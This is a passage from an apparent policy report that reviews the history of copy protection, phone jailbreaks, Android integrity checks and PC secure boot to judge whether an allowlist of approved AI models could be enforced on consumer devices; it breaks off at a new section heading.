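The first attack came in December 2006, when a programmer calling himself muslix64 released a decryption program for HD DVD, a rival format with the same protection. Other people soon recovered keys from players. The licensing body revoked them quickly, but new keys kept leaking, according to the Chaos Computer Club's *Full AACSess*. Revocation did not affect discs already sold or copies already decrypted. Customers who used an affected player program had to update it before it would play new discs.

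Ultra HD Blu-ray, the 4K disc format, brought hardware attestation to home PCs. To play these discs, a PC needed SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment. Researchers had found a series of flaws in SGX, and fixing one usually meant updating the PC's firmware. PC makers took between 37 and 329 days to release these updates, and many owners would not have known how to install them. CyberLink, whose PowerDVD was the only licensed player for PCs, therefore accepted machines that were not fully up to date. *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes recovering the film keys from one of these machines. Attestation could identify the outdated PCs, but CyberLink would have lost customers by rejecting them. A regulator enforcing an allowlist of models would also have to choose between accepting outdated machines and shutting out their owners, but with far more machines.

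HDCP protects video sent from a player to a screen. The player checks that the screen holds valid keys, then encrypts the video. In 2001, cryptographers showed that someone with the keys from a few dozen devices could work out the master key used to generate all the others. The master key appeared online in 2010, and Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed that it was genuine. Anyone with the master key could produce new device keys, so revoking compromised ones became useless. Intel threatened to sue people who used the master key in products. 4K equipment uses a redesigned version of HDCP.

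Streaming services can respond faster because each player has to request a licence, so they can refuse outdated players without waiting for a new disc. But Google's Widevine, which most browsers use, has failed more than once. In 2016, two researchers reported a flaw in Chrome that let users save decrypted films, and in 2019 another researcher announced that he had broken Widevine's software-only version. Google can fix such flaws through updates, and services limit the damage by reserving their best quality for devices with stronger protection. Even so, unprotected copies of new films and series usually appear online within hours or days.

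### One copy for everyone

In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two fellow Microsoft engineers predicted that such leaks would always happen and that a single leak would be enough. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. They assumed that some buyers of any widely sold work will be able to copy it, that people will copy things that interest them if they can, and that fast connections link these people together.

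The first assumption is hard to avoid when a work sells in large numbers. Suppose only one buyer in a million is able and willing to unlock a film and share it, and five million people buy it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^5,000,000 ≈ 99.3%

If the lock were ten times better, so that only one buyer in ten million could open it, the chance that at least one buyer could do so would fall to 39%. The benefit would be limited, because somebody who can open one film can usually open thousands.

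Once someone unlocks a film, the copy plays on any device, so nobody else has to break the protection. Console makers, by contrast, can rely on the difficulty of unlocking each additional console. Giving every film player its own keys limits the spread of tools for breaking the protection, but it doesn't stop people from sharing an unlocked copy.

Biddle and colleagues also considered watermark detection, which resembles an allowlist of models. The film industry wanted players to look for a watermark, a hidden mark in the picture or sound, and refuse to play marked films that lacked a licence. Biddle's team thought this would fail. Buyers would prefer players without a detector, so manufacturers would include one only if the law required it. People would find ways to remove the watermark, and the secret key inside every detector would leak. PC owners could replace a software detector, and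 a hardware detector would be "ineffective within days of deployment", although customers expect to keep their hardware for years.

An allowlist would avoid two of these weaknesses. Devices would refuse a file whose approval had been stripped, and they would hold only a public key, so there would be no secret to leak. The objections about buyers' preferences and replaceable software would still apply. Ordinary film protection is easier to sell than an allowlist because a player with it still plays everything that a player without it can.

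The prediction about leaks has held up well for more than 20 years, but films remain a profitable business. Britain's Sky television was losing about 5% of its revenue to forged smartcards in mid-1995, which hurt the business but did not threaten it. DVD sales grew after DeCSS, and by 2008 Disney was making most of its money from them. Netflix had more than 300 million paying subscribers at the end of 2024, even though pirated copies of its programmes were free.

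Biddle and colleagues had partly expected this. They wrote that companies would have to compete with the darknet on convenience and low cost, and that few people would bother to download a film illegally when renting one cost a few dollars. They also thought that even weak copy protection could work well if copies spread only within small, separate groups. Their prediction that sellers would probably earn more from unprotected files was less accurate. Music shops did move to unprotected downloads, but film companies kept copy protection and did well with subscriptions.

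It is hard to say how much the locks contributed to that success. They probably stop casual copying between friends, and they let studios decide which features licensed players may have. Low prices and convenience may have contributed more, since anyone determined to find a free copy can.

A studio can tolerate leaks because its loss depends on how many people stop paying. If 5% of viewers watch pirated copies, it loses at most about 5% of its revenue, and usually less, because some of them would never have paid. The harm from serious AI misuse is not proportional to the number of people who get past a lock. If the lock stops 95% of people from running a dangerous model, the remaining 5% probably include most of those who wanted it for an attack, because they have the strongest reason to look for a way round. One successful attack could do more harm than all the prevented uses would have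 done together.

A lock that some people can bypass could still reduce harms that many people cause on impulse. Someone who would make sexual images of a classmate with an app that installs in two minutes might not bother to find an unlocked computer. For such misuse, halving the number of offenders would roughly halve the harm. The record of film copy protection is therefore more encouraging about preventing common, low-effort abuse than about preventing rare attacks by determined people.

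With open-weight models, an unprotected copy also exists from the start. Only a company that sold encrypted weights would be in a position like a film studio's. Biddle and colleagues listed five things a darknet needs: a source of copies, a network, storage, a way to search, and devices that can play the copies. Lawsuits had worked best against search, by shutting down central indexes such as Napster's. An allowlist would target the devices, which were already widespread.

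### What the law adds

Because copy protection can fail, film companies also rely on the law. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 generally makes it illegal to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also bans making or selling tools for doing so.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. The current exemptions, listed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*, let film students and documentary makers copy short clips for criticism and let schools add captions for disabled students. Libraries may copy a damaged disc if they cannot buy a replacement at a fair price and no service offers the film to them.

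Phone owners have two exemptions. One covers unlocking, which lets them connect a phone to another company's network, and the other covers jailbreaking, which lets them run software that the manufacturer has not approved. The jailbreaking exemption dates from 2010, and Techdirt's *Surprising New DMCA Exceptions* (2010) called it surprising because earlier exemptions had done so little for consumers. The unlocking exemption ended for newly bought phones in 2013, and Congress restored it by law in 2014.

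Exemptions can also lapse because nobody petitions to renew them. This happened in 2024 to an exemption that let disabled people use alternative controllers for video games, even though the Copyright Office had supported it in 2021 and urged Congress to make it permanent, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). In the current round, the Office intends to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions until October 2030. It will examine the remaining one, for repairing medical devices, more closely after opponents objected, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

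These exemptions cover bypassing a lock but not selling the tools to do it, so a teacher may be allowed to copy a clip but have no legal product for copying it. The player can't apply the exemption itself because it can't detect why someone wants a copy. Erickson and Mulligan thought that rules that depend on purpose and context might never translate fully into code. In 2004 they called copy protection "just the first wave" of technologies that would enforce wider public policies on people's devices. An allowlist of models would be a later example, and it would have the same difficulty making exceptions for researchers.

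Enforcement has worked better against companies than against free software, so the law kept copying tools out of shops but could not remove them from the internet. In 2004, US courts stopped 321 Studios from selling its popular DVD-copying programs, and the company closed that year. DeCSS had no company behind it. When courts ordered people to take it down, supporters saw this as censorship and reproduced the code on foreign websites, on T-shirts and in songs. Norway prosecuted Johansen, who was finally acquitted in 2003. When the Blu-ray licensing body demanded in 2007 that websites remove a leaked key, the publicity spread the key much further.

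The law also discouraged security research. In 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson said he had broken HDCP but would not publish his work for fear of prosecution or a lawsuit under the DMCA. As a result, manufacturers learned less about the flaw, and the master key still became public nine years later. An exemption now covers good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, although researchers may still be liable under other laws.

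In 2024 the Copyright Office refused a similar exemption for testing whether AI systems produce biased or otherwise harmful output. Academics had described a "chilling effect" on their work, and the telecommunications agency NTIA supported them. The Office replied that the obstacle was the companies' control over their online platforms, which an exemption from section 1201 would not change.

Section 1201 would be poorly suited to protecting a lock on open-weight models. It is meant to stop people from accessing copyrighted works without permission, and someone who downloads an open-weight model normally has its developer's permission. On phones, the jailbreaking exemption might protect an owner who removed the lock to run a lawfully obtained AI app. The exemption covers only portable devices with a mobile operating system, so it does not extend to ordinary PCs. A government that wanted to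 punish people for removing the lock would probably need a new law.

### What paying customers lost

The music company Sony BMG did the worst damage in 2005, when it sold CDs that installed hidden software on customers' PCs. CDs have to play on ordinary equipment that holds no keys, so the company could not encrypt the music and tried to control the computer instead. When a customer inserted a disc, a licence agreement appeared, and the PC ejected the disc if the customer declined. Accepting the agreement installed a rootkit, a program that hides deep in the operating system. It intercepted all use of the CD drive and stopped other programs from playing Sony's music. According to *Copyright and DRM*, the software also included code that infringed other people's copyright. Virus writers soon used the rootkit to hide their own software. Microsoft classified it as malware and removed it from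 people's machines, and Sony BMG recalled the discs.

Intel left SGX out of its 11th-generation Core chips and all later ones, and it confirms that PCs with these chips cannot play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. Many customers seem to have learned of this only in January 2022, when gHacks and other outlets reported it (*Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-ray playback on PCs*, 2022). The discs and drives still worked, but the PCs lacked SGX, which was meant to verify the player.

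CyberLink warns in *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* that new drivers or a new version of Windows may end playback on older PCs too. It advises customers to keep their 7th- to 10th-generation processors and to check before installing updates. People who want to watch their own films may therefore have to delay updates that could contain security fixes. Probably few people were affected, since few PCs still have disc drives, as What Hi-Fi?'s *Intel discontinues support for UHD Blu-ray discs in its newest PC chips* pointed out, and ordinary 1080p discs still play. If an allowlist of AI models depended on a feature that a chipmaker later dropped, every new PC would be affected. The regulator would have to either let those PCs run any model or block even approved ones.

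Copy protection more often lowers streaming customers' picture quality than blocks their access. A 4K film may play at a lower resolution on a 4K monitor that lacks the right version of HDCP. Netflix sends high-definition video only to Android phone models that Google has certified for the hardware-protected version of Widevine. OnePlus launched its 5 and 5T phones in 2017 without that certification, and owners who wanted high-definition Netflix later had to send their phones back to the company for an upgrade.

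Small software developers have a similar problem. Browsers need a licence from Google to use Widevine, and in 2020 Google stopped supplying it to open-source browsers. The makers of Firefox had opposed this kind of copy protection but adopted it anyway, because they expected most of their users to switch to another browser if Netflix stopped working.

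## Locked iPhones and Android phones

Phones, like consoles, have locks that restrict which programs can run. Apple has locked the iPhone from the start and has become much better at it. Android, which Google develops and most other phones run, has always been more open, and many manufacturers let owners replace the operating system. But it has moved closer to Apple's approach. From January 2027, Google will require app developers worldwide to identify themselves, including those who distribute apps outside its store.

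### From 11 days to no public jailbreak

The first iPhone came with a few apps and no way to add others except a jailbreak, according to MacTechNews' *Erster Jailbreak für iOS 26 erschienen*. Hackers took 11 days to produce the first partial jailbreak. For years afterwards, new iPhones and new versions of their operating system, iOS, usually had a public jailbreak within weeks or months. A jailbreak released in February 2013 was used on nearly seven million devices in four days.

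| iPhone or system | Released | First public jailbreak | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First iPhone | June 2007 | July 2007 | 11 days |
| iPhone 4S | October 2011 | January 2012 | 3 months |
| iOS 6 | September 2012 | February 2013 | 4½ months |
| iOS 9 | September 2015 | October 2015 | 4 weeks |
| iPhone 15 Pro | September 2023 | August 2026, for old system versions only | Nearly 3 years |
| iOS 26 | September 2025 | August 2026, for older devices only | 326 days |
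| iOS 27 | Autumn 2026 | None as of early December 2026 | |

On iOS 26, the tool released in August 2026, Dopamine 3.0, works only on the first two versions and only on devices with Apple's A12 and A13 chips, according to TechSpot's *A jailbreak for iOS 26 is finally here, 326 days after launch*. The only iPhones with those chips that can run iOS 26 are the iPhone 11 family and the 2020 iPhone SE. Dopamine also supports newer models up to the iPhone 15 Pro, but only if their owners have installed no updates since March 2024. There appears to be no public jailbreak for the iPhone 16, 17 or 18.

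Researchers have nevertheless broken into current iPhones. In October 2026, the security company Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of iOS 27.0.1 that survived a restart, the first such jailbreak since iOS 9. It also worked on Apple's new folding phone, the iPhone Duo. Calif said it would not release the tool, and Apple's next update, iOS 27.2, closed most of the flaws, according to MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert*. On 3 November, Calif showed an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, a setting with extra protection for people such as journalists and politicians. *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that the phone remained compromised after an update to iOS 27.2. Calif does not plan to release a tool for this attack either.

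### Flaws that no update could fix

Apple can correct most flaws with an update, but not those in the boot ROM. In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published a boot ROM flaw called checkm8, which affected every model from the iPhone 4S of 2011 to the iPhone X of 2017. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) put the number of affected devices in the hundreds of millions and described the flaw as the first of its kind published since 2010. By November, other hackers had used it to build a free jailbreak. Checkm8 was a class break, although it required a cable connection to the phone and its effect ended whenever the phone restarted.

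The chips Apple introduced in 2018 lacked this flaw but had another. *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips* (Mendes, 2026) reports that a team called Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, a boot ROM flaw in the A12 and A13 chips, in June 2026 after coordinating the disclosure with Apple. Some devices with these chips could still run the latest iOS, according to TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips*. The flaw must be combined with others to make a complete jailbreak.

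Every iPhone introduced between 2009 and the summer of 2020 now has a publicly known weakness that Apple cannot repair. No such weakness is publicly known in the iPhone 12 or later iPhones. The boot ROM of the 2018 phones went nearly eight years without a public break, longer than most people keep a phone. An allowlist of AI models on phones could probably still work despite breaks this late, because phones that old have so little memory. The iPhone 11 has 4 GB, barely enough for a heavily quantized model of 4 billion weights.

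### Why jailbreaks became private

Apple designs both the iPhone's main chip and its operating system, so it can build defences into the hardware. Calif writes that building them into the hardware has made them significantly harder to bypass. The latest, Memory Integrity Enforcement, makes it harder to exploit a common kind of programming error, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. It arrived in 2025 with the A19 chip. ElcomSoft, which sells tools for extracting data from phones, admits in *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* that its software works on earlier chips but fails on the A19.

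Apple also sends updates directly to every supported iPhone, and it soon stops approving the previous version, so owners who have updated can't go back. In July 2026, for example, an update fixed a flaw that could have let a malicious app bypass the signature check, according to Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6*. Once hackers publish a jailbreak, Apple can usually fix the flaws it relies on within weeks.

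People who publish iPhone flaws also give up the chance of a large payment. In October 2025, Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million for reporting a set of flaws, with bonuses that could take it above $5 million. In 2024, Crowdfense, which buys flaws and sells them to governments, offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone. Attacks now require combining several flaws, and the security company iVerify argues that this complexity moved the work from public jailbreakers to commercial firms that keep their techniques secret.

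The lack of a public jailbreak is weak evidence that nobody has one. In 2016, the FBI paid a private company about $900,000 to get into a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.3 and iPadOS 26.3* lists a flaw that someone may have used in "an extremely sophisticated attack" against particular people before Apple knew of it. According to IntoMobile (2026), the companies that sell phone-cracking systems to police almost certainly had techniques similar to usbliter8 before it became public.

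Private attacks can also spread. *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, a forum post that quotes Google's security researchers, describes one set of iPhone flaws that several spyware companies and suspected state-backed groups had used since at least November 2025 against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. In *How Leaked Exploit Chains Fueled the Age of AI-Accelerated iOS Attacks*, iVerify researchers Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki argue that leaked tools and AI are ending the period in which iPhone attacks were rare and expensive. iVerify sells phone security, so it benefits from this view, but Calif's experience supports it. Rechsteiner writes that Calif's team reportedly has access to an unreleased OpenAI model that can help it build some kinds of attack within hours.

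A secret exploit worth millions of dollars would not help ordinary owners run unapproved AI models. A lock like the iPhone's could therefore restrict most people to approved models for years, though a government or a rich criminal group could still bypass it.

Apple's lock also benefited from a fall in demand for jailbreaks. The App Store opened in 2008, and later versions of iOS added many of the features that people had jailbroken their phones to get. iPhone owners can already run open-weight models in ordinary App Store apps without a jailbreak, but an allowlist would give some of them a new reason to want one.

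### Android phones that owners may unlock

Android phones also use secure boot, but many let the owner turn off part of it. Google's Pixel phones, for example, have an official option to unlock the bootloader. Unlocking erases the phone's data, so a thief can't use it to read the owner's messages, and the phone then shows a warning whenever it starts. The owner can install a different operating system, such as LineageOS, which keeps old phones up to date, or GrapheneOS, which focuses on privacy and security.

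Few people replace the operating system on their Android phones. LineageOS, one such replacement, has had active installations in the low millions, compared with more than three billion Android devices. But anyone who replaces the operating system also replaces whatever checks it contained, so an allowlist of models would be optional on phones that can be unlocked. To make it binding, manufacturers would have to stop allowing unlocking or keep the check in a part of the phone that unlocking doesn't affect.

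Some manufacturers have already removed the option to unlock their phones, for other reasons. Huawei stopped giving out unlocking codes in 2018, saying it wanted to spare customers the problems that replacement operating systems can cause. Samsung removed the option in 2025 with version 8 of its One UI software, though its American phones had already lacked it for years. Xiaomi still allows unlocking but limits each account to one phone a year. In the United States, the network operator Verizon sells phones that owners can't unlock, including Pixels.

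### How an app can refuse an altered phone

Google allows bootloader unlocking on its own phones, but its Play Integrity service lets app developers block unlocked phones. A banking app, for example, can request a verdict on the phone from Google. The phone's trusted execution environment signs a statement of whether the bootloader is locked and which operating system started. Google checks the signature and other evidence and returns a verdict, and the bank decides how to respond.

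The verdict has three levels. On recent phones, the upper two depend on evidence from the hardware, because altered software could otherwise report a false status. The highest level also requires a security update from the past year. The owner of an unlocked phone can still use it, but may lose access to a banking app, contactless payments and some games. For most people, that loss is a stronger deterrent to unlocking than the warning at start-up.

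The weak point has been the keys that sign these statements. Google's rules allowed manufacturers to put the same key in batches of 100,000 phones so that apps couldn't use it to identify a phone and track its owner. But this also means that a single leaked key can make any number of altered phones look genuine. Keys have leaked repeatedly, and people have traded them online.

Google adds leaked keys to a public revocation list. If a full batch of phones shares a leaked key, revoking it can make up to 99,999 other phones fail the check, even though their owners did nothing wrong. Newer phones avoid this by regularly collecting short-lived certificates from Google. A leak then does much less damage, but a phone must keep connecting to Google to pass the check. Attestation for AI models would involve the same trade-off between privacy, resistance to leaks and offline use.

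Play Integrity would not by itself stop a phone from running a downloaded model, which works offline.

### Approval for every Android developer

Android users have always been able to install apps from outside Google's store. In August 2025, Google announced that it would extend its store's identity checks to the developers of those apps. Developers must register with Google, show government identification, accept its terms and usually pay a fee. Phones treat apps from unregistered developers as unverified.

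The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and as of early December 2026 it still applies only in those countries. It begins with apps from participating stores, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026). *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google has confirmed a worldwide rollout from January 2027, and that the affected stores include Samsung's Galaxy Store and those of several other manufacturers. The requirement will eventually cover every source of apps, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026).

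People can still install unverified apps through what Google calls an "advanced flow", a series of steps that includes a 24-hour wait. The wait is meant to counter scams in which a caller claims that someone's savings are in danger and talks them into installing a malicious app. It gives the victim time to become suspicious or ask somebody else.

Google justifies the rule by saying that anonymous criminals can return under a new name as soon as it blocks one of their apps. It said in 2025 that it had found more than 50 times as much malware from internet sources as in apps from its own store. It compared verification to an airport identity check, which confirms who a traveller is but doesn't search their bags. The malware figure is Google's own and suggests that apps from outside the store are a real danger, but it doesn't measure how many criminals an identity check would stop. Google can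 only measure that after the rule has been in force for some time.

The campaign Keep Android Open objects that Google will decide who may write software for phones that other people own. It also says the rule has "no opt-out", which is wrong while the advanced flow exists, though Google could later make that route harder or close it. The objection is most serious for F-Droid, a store of free, open-source apps that has called the rule an existential threat. Volunteers write many of its apps, and some will not want to give Google their identity. F-Droid says it can't register on their behalf. Anonymity also protects people who write apps for dissidents.

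The speed of this change matters more for an AI allowlist than what Google is checking. Thirteen months after the announcement, the rule was in force on certified phones running versions of Android as old as Android 7, from 2016. Google needed no new chips because these phones already contain software that Google can update remotely. A check on AI models delivered the same way could reach many phones that people already own.

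The developer verification rule applies only to Android phones that Google has certified. It doesn't cover most phones sold in China, which come without Google's services, or phones running GrapheneOS. Because verification covers developers and not the contents of their apps, a registered developer can still publish an app that runs any model.

### What the locks cost phone owners

Some banking and government apps won't run on GrapheneOS. Google has not certified the system, so it fails the upper levels of Play Integrity. Yet GrapheneOS has strong security features and can prove through hardware attestation that it is unaltered, while a certified phone that has missed several years of security updates may pass the middle level. Developers can choose to accept GrapheneOS's attestation separately, but most have little reason to do the extra work for so few customers.

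The problem is more serious when a public service depends on the check. In 2025, developers objected to plans to include Play Integrity in the European Union's age-verification app. People would have needed a phone approved by an American company to prove their age to a European website. A government that required approved AI models might create a similar dependence on Apple and Google, since it would probably need them to enforce the rule.

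Manufacturers often stop updating cheap phones after two or three years. A phone that keeps its original system then eventually fails Play Integrity's highest level because its last security update is too old. The owner can get newer updates by installing LineageOS, but the phone still fails because that system is not approved. If the bootloader is permanently locked, the owner can't install LineageOS at all. Longer support has reduced this problem for new phones. Google and Samsung promise seven years of updates on their best models, and since June 2025 the European Union has required at least five years of updates after a model leaves the market.

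Security testers also lose access. They used jailbroken iPhones to see what an app stores and whether it leaks passwords. Cellebrite warns that the shortage of jailbreaks for current systems has pushed some testers towards dubious online tools and sellers who may be running scams, though the company has an interest in saying so because it sells alternatives. Anyone checking how AI apps behave on locked phones would have much the same difficulty.

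Outside China, almost every smartphone runs either iOS or certified Android, so Apple and Google decide what nearly everyone can easily install. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, after the US Justice Department asked it to. The developer said the app was lawful and protected speech. If Apple and Google also controlled a list of approved models, governments could press them to remove a model in the same way.

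### App stores as a place to check models

Apple and Google could restrict AI models on phones without changing the hardware. Both companies' app stores carry apps that let people download open-weight models and run them offline. Apple forbids apps from downloading code that changes what they do, but weights are data, so this rule doesn't normally apply to them. Either company could require these apps to load only models on an approved list, and reject or remove apps that don't comply.

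A rule allowing only approved model weights would be easier to enforce on an iPhone than on an open PC, because Apple already reviews almost every app the public can install on an iPhone. Even in the European Union, where the law has required Apple to allow other app stores since 2024, Apple still checks and signs their apps. On Android, Google could enforce the rule fully in its own store but would have to decide how to handle apps from elsewhere.

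App review doesn't catch every banned app. Apple's and Google's app stores both ban apps that create fake nude images of real people, yet in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens of them in each store. Reviewers would also have to work out whether an app contained a model, since many photo editors, keyboards and games now do. Removing an app from a store normally doesn't delete it from phones that already have it.

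A rule in Apple's and Google's app stores would be cheaper and quicker than new chips, and the companies could reverse it if it did too much harm. It might prevent a good deal of casual misuse, because most people install apps only from the store that comes with their phone. It would do much less about dangerous models that need a gaming graphics card or a large laptop, since PC owners can install programs without a store.

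## Secure boot and TPMs on personal computers

A rule that allowed only approved models would change an open PC far more than a phone or a console. But most PCs sold in the past ten years already have a TPM and start-up firmware that verifies signatures, both of which could be used to enforce such a rule. Manufacturers began adding security chips like the TPM in the early 2000s, during a long public argument over whether the chips would protect owners or control them.

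### Palladium and the trusted-computing debate

The argument began in June 2002, when Levy's Newsweek article *The Big Secret* described Palladium, Microsoft's plan to remake the PC. Microsoft hoped Palladium would stop viruses, hackers and spammers, and thought the first parts might be ready in 2004, according to eWeek's *Microsofts Latest Security Plan*.

Seth Schoen, a technologist at the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, explained the design the following year in *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003). New hardware, he wrote, would stop programs from reading one another's memory and protect what the user typed and saw on the screen. It would also encrypt files so that only the program that made them could open them, and let a PC attest to the software it was running. Ordinary Windows programs would still run.

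Some critics expected Palladium to restrict which programs could run. *Microsoft Palladium*, a page from the privacy group EPIC, lists blocking malicious programs among Palladium's features. Schoen, also a critic, wrote that the design did not need to ban any programs because it protected them from each other. He said working out which programs were bad would be "truly a daunting task", and he thought users would reject a PC that ran only what some authority had signed. An allowlist of models would require both deciding which models to approve and blocking the rest.

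Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, made the best-known criticism of the plan. In *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), he argued that the technology would transfer control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software on it. Companies could use that control to keep customers from leaving. For example, a law firm with protected documents from a thousand clients would need each client's permission before it could switch to another word processor.

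Supporters pointed out that owners could switch the technology off. Anderson replied that the chip would then withhold the keys to their files and bank accounts, and that by 2008 switching it off might be intolerable. He also predicted that media players would check songs against a blacklist of pirated tracks, and that police and courts would then ask for other material to be added until the blacklist covered political writing. This is close to a check on model weights, although a blacklist still lets a PC open any file not on it.

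Anderson called the chip "Fritz", after Senator Fritz Hollings, who introduced a bill in March 2002 to make copy-protection technology compulsory in consumer electronics. Intel and other technology companies opposed the bill, and it failed. It is probably the closest American precedent for a law requiring PCs to check what their owners open.

Safford (2002), an IBM researcher giving his own views, had answered an earlier version of Anderson's criticisms in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*. He complained that people were confusing Palladium with the much simpler chip that became the TPM. That chip only answered requests and could not stop a program from running. Its designers wanted to protect owners' keys from outside attackers and had not tried to make it resist the owner. IBM did not keep the records it would need to vouch for its chips to a third party, because no customer had asked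 for that.

Safford was right about the chip, but Anderson was more concerned with what software companies might build on it. Safford conceded that somebody could create a blacklist, but said this was possible with or without the chip.

The industry alliance behind the chip became the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) in 2003. Two years later it published principles for using the technology, which said that owners should opt in and that coercing people was "not an appropriate use". A draft had accepted coercion where it was "completely appropriate", an exception that Schoen (2004), in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles*, called large enough "to fit an industry through". A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2005) praised the published document but noted that the TCG had no way to enforce it. The TCG admitted that it could do little about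 a manufacturer determined to ignore the principles.

Schoen instead proposed a hardware change he called Owner Override, which would let an owner sitting at the PC make it attest to any software, whatever was really running. A virus could not do this, so a bank would still detect tampering the customer didn't know about. But the bank could no longer punish a customer for choosing a different browser. Schoen acknowledged that the override would make attestation useless against cheating in online games. It would also make attestation useless for enforcing an allowlist of models, because the owner could report an approved model while running another. The TCG never adopted the idea.

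Palladium never shipped as planned. Software and hardware companies balked at rewriting their programs for it, according to BetaNews' *Longhorn to Feature Next-Gen Security* (2005). Schoen (2005) reported from a Microsoft conference that the next version of Windows would not support remote attestation and would instead use the TPM to encrypt the disk in case someone stole the computer. This feature, BitLocker, arrived with Windows Vista and left owners free to copy their own files. Microsoft acknowledged that a skilled person could defeat the TPM by attacking the hardware, but few laptop thieves would try.

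Anderson expected the TPM to move inside the main processor, where it would be harder to attack, and in most new PCs it has. A determined owner can still break into it. In 2023, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin used cheap equipment and a few hours of physical access to extract the secrets from the TPM built into two generations of AMD processors.

### Who decides what a PC may start

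Secure boot reached ordinary PCs with Windows 8 in 2012. On an iPhone, Apple holds all the keys, but on a PC they are divided among several companies. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes who holds which keys. The PC's manufacturer usually holds the platform key, which controls who can change the other keys. Microsoft and often the manufacturer hold keys at the next level, which let them edit two lists in the firmware, one of certificates and programs it accepts and one of those it must refuse.

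Nearly every PC comes with Microsoft's certificates on the first list, so in practice Microsoft decides what a new PC will start. To let Linux start, Microsoft signs small programs called shims. Each shim carries the key of a Linux distributor, such as Ubuntu or Fedora, and uses it to check the rest of the system. The distributor can then update Linux without a new signature from Microsoft.

Owners can usually overrule these choices. For Windows 8 PCs with Intel or AMD processors, Microsoft required manufacturers to let someone at the keyboard turn secure boot off or install their own keys. With Windows 10 in 2015, Microsoft stopped requiring the option to turn secure boot off, but most manufacturers have kept it.

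Microsoft once sold locked PCs running Windows RT, which came out in October 2012 for devices with Arm processors. Owners could not turn off secure boot and could install programs only from Microsoft's store. Within three months a hacker had published a way to run other desktop programs. Few people bought the devices, and in July 2013 Microsoft wrote off $900 million, mostly on unsold Surface RT tablets. Customers disliked the shortage of familiar programs, which was due partly to the lock and partly to the different processor.

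### Signed programs that should no longer start

In March 2023 the security company ESET confirmed that BlackLotus, malware that criminals had been selling for $5,000, could get past secure boot on fully updated Windows 11 PCs. It used an old Microsoft boot program with a known flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022, but secure boot still accepted the old version because its signature was valid and it was not on the list of programs to refuse. Nvidia's leaked driver had defeated the mining limiter in the same way.

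Microsoft was slow to revoke the old program because doing so would have stopped many recovery discs and backups from starting. It released a further fix in May 2023 but left the revocation off by default, and still had not made it compulsory by late 2025.

The next failure happened because some PC makers forgot to replace a test platform key before selling their machines. The firmware supplier AMI had given them the key labelled "DO NOT TRUST". In July 2024 the security company Binarly reported that the secret half of one such key had been in a public code repository since 2022, with weak protection. More than 200 models from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro relied on that key, and hundreds more used other test keys. Binarly later found test keys in about 8% of the roughly 10,000 firmware files that people submitted to its checking tool. Each affected model needed a firmware update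 from its manufacturer.

Old signatures were a problem again in July 2026, when secure boot was still accepting 11 outdated shims with known weaknesses, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* (2026). Harper reported in *Forgotten Microsoft-Signed Bootloaders Let Hackers Bypass Secure Boot For 11 Years* (2026) that the shims could be used to bypass secure boot for more than a decade. Microsoft has now revoked them.

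Quick revocation can also disrupt legitimate users. In August 2024, a Windows update that blocked vulnerable Linux boot programs also stopped Linux from starting on some PCs with both systems installed. Microsoft took nine months to release a full fix. A regulator that withdrew approval from a popular AI model would face similar pressure to wait.

### The certificates that expired in 2026

The secure boot certificates Microsoft originally issued in 2011 expired on 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), a PC without the replacements still starts normally and gets ordinary Windows updates. But it can't receive new protection for the start-up process, including additions to the list of programs to block, so it becomes less secure over time.

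Most PCs received the new Secure Boot certificates automatically. Some needed a firmware update first, but their manufacturers may no longer support them. In July Microsoft blocked the certificate update on some Windows 11 PCs because it was failing, according to Collins (2026), in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026* reports that Windows 10 PCs outside Microsoft's extended support programme do not get the certificates. On PCs with both Windows and Linux, Windows updates the certificates that Linux relies on, according to a Microsoft notice reposted by itelio (2025).

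The keys used to sign an allowlist of models would also need replacing eventually. An old PC that missed the change could not verify models approved with the new key, so it would refuse them, however safe they were. The regulator could keep signing with the old key for those PCs, but not if that key had leaked.

### Games that check the player's PC

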